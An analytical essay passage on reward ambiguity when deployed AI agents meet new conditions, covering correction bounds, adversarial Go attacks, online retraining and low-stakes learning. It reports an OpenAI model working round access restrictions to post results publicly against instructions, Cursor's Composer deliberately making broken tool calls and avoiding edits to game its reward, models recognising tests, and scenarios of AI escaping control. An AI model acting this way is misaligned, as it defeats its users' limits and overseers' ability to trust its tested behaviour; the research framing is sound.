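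Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, criticise the usual way of modelling a small agent, which is to limit its memory or computation. They regard such limits as ad hoc and at odds with the progress that has come from making models larger. They instead place the agent inside its environment, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. An agent that is part of its world is always smaller than that world, however much its capacity grows.

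However, their conclusion that an agent should never stop learning applies to a particular goal, which they call interactivity. It measures how well the agent keeps adapting its behaviour by learning to predict new things, so an agent that stops learning will do badly. A delivery robot has a different goal, and it might reach the best possible policy after a week. The robot is vastly smaller than the city around it, but most of the city has no bearing on which corridor to take. Being smaller than its environment therefore isn't enough to show that an agent will keep meeting conditions that matter.

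The evidence from simulations is also limited. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) argue that existing test environments for continual learning contain unnatural shifts and don't reflect the situation of a small agent in a large world very well.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with a rival, the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, an agent trained in a good enough simulation of the world might transfer to the real one automatically. This would remove many surprises about dynamics, but it would not settle which reward is right. A perfect model of how water spreads across a floor doesn't include whether the robot's owner minds the water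 being there.

### Correcting the agent after each mistake

A more hopeful way to handle an endless stream of new tasks is to let the agent make mistakes and have a person correct them. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proves that the number of corrections can be bounded even if the tasks never stop changing.

In their model, a person has a reward that stays the same in every task, and each task adds a known reward. A parking task might reward the car for getting into the space, while the person's underlying reward covers courtesy, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. For each new task, the agent proposes a policy. The person accepts it if it falls short of the best possible policy by no more than ε. Otherwise it counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best policy.

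In the wet floor example, suppose the robot knows only that the penalty for crossing water is between 0 and 10, so it assumes the middle value, 5. One day a detour would lose 4 points, so the robot takes it. The true penalty is 3, so the owner would have driven through the water and lost one point fewer. The owner's correction shows that the penalty is below 5, and the robot now assumes 2.5.

Each mistake halves the range. If the owner tolerates losses of up to 0.5, the robot can make at most four mistakes about wet floors, because after four the middle of the range is within 0.32 of the true penalty. This limit holds regardless of how many wet days there are or how much each detour reduces the reward.

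When the reward has d unknown numbers, the candidate rewards fill a d-dimensional region, which the algorithm encloses in an ellipsoid (a stretched ball). The agent acts on the reward at the centre. When the person corrects the agent, the person's policy is better than the agent's by more than ε under the true reward, but no better under the reward at the centre. The true reward must therefore lie on a known side of a cut through the centre. The algorithm discards the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains.

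Each cut divides the volume by at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). A small region around the true reward survives every cut, so the volume cannot shrink forever. Amin and colleagues compare the first ellipsoid with the smallest one possible and conclude that the agent makes at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes. Here the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, and ε is a loss per step, averaged with discounting. The number d is one less than the number of states, or the number of features if the reward is a weighted sum of features.

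With ten features and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises it only to about 1,570. But with 100 states and no features, the limit at ε = 0.1 is about 118,500, which is finite but large. A better algorithm might need fewer corrections, but Amin and colleagues also prove that the number of mistakes must grow at least in proportion to d × ln(1/ε) if the tasks arrive in the worst possible order.

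The agent does far better if it can choose the tasks. In one design, the person can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state with a reward of zero. The agent adds a known bonus or penalty for staying, and the person's choice shows whether the state's unknown reward is above or below a threshold. Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so seven demonstrations are enough to find all the rewards to within 0.01.

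#### What the limit on mistakes assumes

The person's reward must stay the same across tasks, which rules out the reader whose tastes change. The agent must know each task's dynamics, and the person's demonstrations must be optimal. All the tasks must also share one list of states or features. If the list has no entry for wet floors, no correction can teach the agent a penalty for them. In an open-ended world, someone may have to keep adding entries, and each addition raises the limit.

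The person also has to notice every serious mistake. Amin and colleagues say that a suboptimal policy arguably should not count as a mistake if the person fails to realise it is suboptimal. That is plausible for matters of taste, such as which route looks tidier, but much less plausible if the robot damages a floor that only gives way a year later.

Above all, the limit on the number of mistakes is useful only if everyone survives them. The theorem counts any loss above ε as one mistake, however large, and in its model there is always a next task in which the agent can use the correction. One of the 1,065 mistakes could destroy the building without violating the limit.

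The mistakes the limit allows can also happen at any time. If the tasks stay similar, the agent learns little about the person's reward but rarely needs to know more, and a single demonstration is enough for a task that never changes. The remaining mistakes can then happen years later, when the tasks change. A long record without corrections may just mean that no task so far has depended on what the agent hasn't learned about the reward.

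Real corrections are less informative than the main theorem assumes, because the person usually shows one trajectory instead of a whole policy. Amin and colleagues prove a version for this case, in which the person checks every action and takes over from the state where the agent went wrong. A fresh demonstration from the starting point might never reach that state. The limit on mistakes grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε², so requiring ten times more precision raises it about a hundredfold.

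### Long-running AI agents in 2026

AI companies now use models that work for hours or days between instructions, which makes it harder for a person to correct each mistake before the next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company gave staff limited access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During monitored use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed, and the company paused access.

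According to the report, earlier models generally stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction on what they could reach, while the new model often kept trying. In one case, it had instructions to post its results only to an internal channel, but the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them publicly. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models failed to find a way and gave up on that part of the task.

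OpenAI also found that steps that each looked acceptable could together lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. Its new monitor therefore reviews the run as a whole and can pause it. The company also built new tests from the incidents, gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing, and trained the model to remember its instructions better, because its models had become worse at this in long runs.

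OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is encouraging, but the replays covered problems OpenAI already knew about, and a few weeks of limited use would not reveal much about rare ones. OpenAI gives no failure rates, so outsiders cannot work out how the risk grows with run length.

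These incidents show behaviour that had not appeared in testing, but they do not by themselves show that reward ambiguity caused it, and OpenAI does not mention it as a cause. The model that posted its results publicly had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. In other long runs, a model may have lost track of what the user had asked for. The comparison with earlier models does not isolate the effect of length, since the new model was also better at finding weaknesses. An earlier model with the same aims might have stopped only because it could get no further.

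Reward ambiguity is still a possible explanation. "Finish the task" and "finish the task within the user's limits" lead to the same behaviour in a model that cannot get past the limits, but to different behaviour in one that can. This resembles the robot that could throw parcels once it gained an arm. To test the explanation, researchers would have to show that both goals fitted the training feedback, and that changing the feedback changed what the model did when it could get past a limit. They would also need to check that the model still remembered the limits when it crossed them.

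OpenAI recommends that tests reflect both the kinds of task and the length of run that a model will face in deployment. This advice applies whatever the cause. Running more short tests will not find a problem that begins only after several hours.

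## Whether any real deployment keeps conditions fixed

Deployment can differ from training in several ways, most of which don't make reward ambiguity matter. The argument that ambiguity is harmless in a fixed environment may therefore have practical value even if no deployment is ever fixed.

### Three meanings of "deployment always shifts"

In the weakest sense, every deployment differs from training, if only because the date has changed. But a change of date doesn't affect how much the delivery robot's routes are worth.

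A stronger claim is that the mix of situations differs measurably. An engineer can test this by training a classifier to tell deployment records from training records. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a random deployment record as more likely to come from deployment than a random training record. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

Ambiguity matters only after a reward-relevant change, when the best behaviour depends on which of the rewards that fit the training data is correct. The AUROC of a classifier that separates deployment from training is a poor guide to whether such a change has occurred. If the owners repaint every corridor, a classifier that sees the robot's camera images can score 1, but the short route is still best. If the short corridor is wet on one trip in 1,000, even a perfect detector of water scores only 0.5005,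 because the other 999 trips look like training. A robot that has learned the wrong reward still loses 3 points on each wet trip.

| | Repainted corridors | Wet floor on 1 trip in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does anything differ? | yes | yes |
| Is the difference easy to measure? | yes | no |
| Do the fitting rewards recommend different behaviour? | no | yes |

An engineer can look for reward-relevant changes directly by keeping several rewards that fit the training data, working out the best action under each one in the new conditions, and flagging every case where those actions differ. This method misses any difference that involves a reward nobody thought to include.

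### Board games

Even a Go program, which plays by the same rules in training and in a tournament, faces different conditions in deployment because its opponents change. From the program's point of view, an opponent's replies are part of the transition dynamics, since they determine which position the program faces next.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes another program, trained only to beat KataGo. It wins by leading KataGo to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. This "cyclic" attack works even when KataGo examines up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

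KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions based on the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the defended program never lost to the original attacker. They then trained the attacker further against the defended program, using only 8% as much computing power as the defence had used, and the attacker's win rate rose from 0 to 92%.

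A different attacker got KataGo to give away two stones, then used the rule against repeating an earlier position to stop KataGo from recapturing. That rule had applied throughout training, and one of KataGo's inputs marked the moves the rule forbids.

Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. The final defender beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. But a newly trained attacker, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of its games against a version of that defender that used a moderate amount of search. Using a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either. They suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself is under little pressure to explore unusual positions.

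Games against ordinary opponents revealed little about these weaknesses. The researchers found them by training programs to look for them, which is feasible in Go because a computer can play huge numbers of games and the rules determine who won.

The rules also settle the reward, so these defeats do not show that reward ambiguity did harm. The premise that the optimiser finds an optimal policy failed instead. In a two-player game like Go, a perfect player can guarantee a minimum result against any opponent, including a new one. KataGo is far better than people at ordinary play, but it isn't perfect.

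A reward-relevant change is still possible under fixed rules if a program has to learn its reward from other players' games. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match where he had a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had spent months studying the program, and that he remarked afterwards that it takes no desperate risks even when it is behind. (He also said that he couldn't be sure of beating it consistently with the same handicap.)

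Suppose a learner infers a reward from the games of an optimal player who was never behind. One reward that fits gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and another gives the winning or losing margin in points.

| Position and move | Result | Reward for winning | Reward for the margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ahead, safe move | wins by 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Ahead, risky move | even chance of winning or losing by 20 | 0.5 | 0 |
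| Behind, safe move | loses by 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Behind, risky move | 20% chance of winning by 1, otherwise loses by 30 | 0.2 | −23.8 |

When the player is ahead, the safe move is best under both rewards. A program that starts two stones behind should gamble under the first reward and play safe under the second. We can't tell which reward is right from the records of a player who was always ahead. The handicap changes only the starting position, and anyone can see it before the first move.

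### Factory controls and driverless cars

A closed industrial process is a stronger candidate for a deployment with fixed conditions. Suppose a controller keeps an oven at 200 degrees, and the oven, recipe and product stay the same for years. The controller's training is consistent with both a reward that is highest when the temperature sensor reads 200 and one that is highest when the oven is actually at 200. If the sensor is accurate, the same actions maximize both rewards.

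Sensors drift, though. If this one's error grows by 0.1 degrees a week, it will read about 5 degrees too low after a year. A controller that optimises the reading will then heat the oven to 205 degrees while its log shows a steady 200. A classifier that compares this year's logged temperatures with last year's would find no change, although the difference between the two rewards has begun to matter. Someone would have to use a second thermometer or inspect the product to notice the drift.

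A technician who recalibrates a plant's temperature sensor every month keeps its error below half a degree. Conditions in such a plant can stay nearly fixed, but only because people keep restoring them. These plants also rarely need a learned reward, since an engineer can write down the target temperature.

Makers of driverless cars limit change by specifying an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a car is meant to drive itself. The domain might cover the mapped streets of one city, below a certain speed and without snow. If it starts to snow, the car can detect that it is outside its domain and stop somewhere safe, so the maker doesn't need to know how the learned reward scores driving in snow.

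The domain limits where and when the car drives, but not everything that can happen there. Suppose one reward penalises driving through a red light, and another penalises ignoring whoever controls the junction. They agree until the lights stick on red and a police officer waves the car through. If that happens once in a million kilometres, a test car that drives 100 kilometres a day would meet it about once in 27 years, while a fleet of 1,000 would meet it about every ten days. The car can check the weather against a list, but it may not recognise an unlisted hand signal as a departure from the domain.

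Other road users may also behave differently around the cars, as in the earlier example of pedestrians who trust a driverless car to stop. Making the domain smaller reduces both the number of surprises and the trips the car can make.

### Systems that retrain on live use

A developer can also let conditions change and keep the training data up to date. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains two of its models this way. One of them, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of its reward, which is 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, a suggestion is worth

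0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, so the model should make one only if p is above 25%.

The training method needs data from the current version of the model, and releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept a 28% higher share of them. For the same number of opportunities, users therefore accept about 1% more suggestions and see far fewer unwanted ones.

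Cursor's other model, Composer, carries out longer coding tasks. Developers usually train such models in simulated environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the user is the hardest part to simulate, so they also train on real users' reactions. They can release a new version about every five hours, after automated tests for serious regressions. In a comparison on live traffic, the code Composer wrote was 2.28% more likely to stay in the project, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

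Frequent retraining keeps the training data within a few hours of current use, but the users, their projects and the model itself still change. Optimisation can also expose flaws in the reward that did not matter before. For example, Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file, so Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail.

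In a simplified case where success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 30%, trying earns −0.4 on average. A broken call earns 0, so the model has an incentive to make one. Cursor fixed this by penalising broken calls. The original and corrected rewards are the same for every valid call, so the difference between them is hard to see in data from a model that rarely makes broken calls.

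Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling, and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to hide with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain. This argument is persuasive for failures users can see, but code with a hidden security flaw may stay in the project for years and still count as a success.

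### Models that can tell a test from real use

Live training also removes a clue about whether an interaction is real. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect a fake environment, and that it behaves differently there than in production.

Capable agents might never face a truly fixed environment, because every test differs from real use in some way, and an agent that can detect the difference can make its behaviour depend on it. Suppose one reward gives 1 for every careful answer, and another gives 1 only for careful answers that somebody grades. If all the training data come from graded tests, both rewards fit the data perfectly, but the best behaviour under each differs once the agent recognises that nobody is grading. Even a change of date, the trivial difference mentioned earlier, could matter if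 the agent uses it to infer that testing is over.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to tell evaluation from deployment. It cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of the nine leading models tested reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models acting as agents. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), that model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

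Models do not always say when they have recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of six open-weight models, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests showed internal signs that the model considered it might be in a test.

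Reports on more recent models have similar findings. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It describes Mythos 5's rates of test awareness as significant, and says the model doesn't always verbalise that awareness. These findings measure different things, so they can't be combined into one rate. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

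A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Anthropic saw only modest effects of this recognition on Opus 4.8's behaviour, but called the trend worth watching. In Opus 4.6, it suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. The model may behave better when it suspects a test. Alternatively, as Anthropic also suggests, considering whether it is being tested may just be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use.

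An AUROC also doesn't measure how much behaviour the training data leave undetermined. Suppose 66% of real cases contain a clue that never occurs in a test, such as a payment that has actually cleared, and the other 34% look exactly like tests. A detector that always spots the clue scores 0.66 + 0.34/2 = 0.83, and the training data leave behaviour undetermined in 66% of real cases. But a detector could also score 0.83 if every clue appeared in both settings and was just more common in one. Unlimited training data would then cover every kind of real case, and a policy that misbehaved in any of them would sometimes misbehave in a test.

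One remedy is for the owner to put the agent into real use and choose at random, after each interaction has ended, whether to grade it and train on it. Nothing the agent sees while it acts can then reveal whether that interaction will be graded. Even if the owner grades only 1% of interactions, every clue that occurs in real use will also occur in the training data, given enough interactions. However, the owner must be able to judge the graded interactions correctly and tolerate whatever happens in them.

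### Options that first appear in deployment

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, considers AI systems that have a real chance to escape human control. Developers can't directly test whether such a system will refuse the chance, because if it doesn't, they may be unable to stop it and try again. They have to train and test it on safe inputs and hope that the good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

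The robot that gained a throwing arm faced a mild version of the problem. Its training contained no throws, but its owner could have watched it throw a few parcels, a kind of test that the developers Carlsmith describes cannot run.

He adds that the problem tends to get worse as systems become more capable. A system good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run on ordinary computers, and one good enough at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to at length. Developers can then safely test fewer inputs, just when they most need to know how the system will behave. Each further increase in capability may also give the system new dangerous options, so success with the first ones does not guarantee success with later ones.

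Carlsmith doesn't conclude that the problem is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. Engineers also sometimes get a complex project right on the first attempt that matters, as with the moon landing. And the system only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will meet, not on every conceivable one.

The comparison with Bob depends on what we already know about people. Carlsmith points out that developers can study an AI system far more thoroughly than psychologists can study a person. They can run it on an enormous range of safe inputs, vary one detail at a time and see how training changes the results. He also hopes that tools for examining a system's internals will help. But a system that recognises tests and behaves well to pass them could make this evidence misleading, so he treats preventing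 such faking as a separate step.

In reward learning, the ambiguity may be easier to resolve than the danger. A labeller can compare written descriptions of an AI system seizing a power station and reporting a fault, without either happening. In principle, noisy comparisons of fragments are enough to settle the reward for both. Carlsmith is similarly optimistic about writing instructions that rule out the most obvious kinds of rogue behaviour, because sabotage or an attempted takeover would flagrantly violate most reasonable instructions.

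But a correct reward for an action does not show what the trained system will do when the action becomes available. The CoinRun agent received the correct reward throughout training and still ran past the coin after the coin was moved. Comparing descriptions can therefore remove much of the ambiguity about what people want, but what the system has learned to pursue remains unknown until it has a real choice.

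### When each mistake is small

The best reply to both arguments is that a change in conditions need not do much harm. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed studying the "low-stakes" case, in which people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

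A system that is updated during deployment still encounters new conditions and may handle them badly at first. Its developers then train it on what happened, so they don't have to anticipate every difficult decision in advance. If a delivery robot loses 3 points each time it wrongly crosses a wet floor, and it makes 20 such trips between updates, it loses 60 points in that period, regardless of how the rest of the building changes.

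Christiano's formal version considers T decisions. Let ρ be the largest difference that a single decision can make to the expected outcome, assuming that the system acts as people want from then on. Let k be the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from what it did. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as people want, within a constant multiple of

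ρk√T.

The total loss can grow without limit, but the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. Suppose ρ = 3 and k = 1, and ignore the constant. Over 10,000 trips the robot loses at most 300 points, or 0.03 per trip. Over a million trips it loses at most 3,000, or 0.003 per trip. If the delay is 100 trips instead, the bound for 10,000 trips is 30,000 points. The robot would lose that much by making the worst possible choice every time, so the guarantee is uninformative until the robot has run for much longer.

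The definition of ρ excludes disasters. Crossing a wet floor has a small ρ because the robot can behave perfectly on the next trip and lose nothing more. Burning down the building has a very large ρ because behaving perfectly afterwards does not restore the building. The limit on repeated mistakes in Amin and colleagues' model had no such condition.

The argument also needs several other things to be true.

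- The developers must have a good enough measure of what people want in the new conditions. Christiano's proof sketch assumes an exact one. A frozen learned reward may not be good enough.
- The harm must show up soon enough to correct. Christiano notes that even without sudden disasters, a situation could deteriorate in thousands of small pieces that people don't understand.
- The system must not be able to corrupt its own training or seize resources before the next update.
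- Training must actually find the better behaviour. The √T limit is a known result for training problems whose error surface is shaped like a bowl, with no misleading dips. The error surfaces of neural networks are not, and Christiano expects a similar limit to hold for them but has no proof.

Cursor's Tab comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. The user loses almost nothing by ignoring a bad suggestion, and the developers see the rejection within hours. But the model handles 400 million requests a day, which means at least 25 million between updates, so an error that affects one request in 1,000 reaches about 25,000 requests before anyone can correct it. Those errors are tolerable if they only show the user an unwanted line of code, but less so if the line deletes a file.

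Christiano did not expect the low-stakes assumption to hold for AI in general. He proposed it to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of preventing disasters, and the low-stakes case covers only part of the first problem. Developers can make more decisions low-stakes by limiting what a system may do without approval, as long as the people who approve its actions understand those actions.

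More capable systems make this harder. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work in the background on longer tasks and return to the user every few hours or less often, so each piece of feedback will cover more decisions and arrive later. Carlsmith's point about capability applies to the size of mistakes as well as the delay, because a system with more dangerous options can do more harm with a single decision before anyone retrains it.
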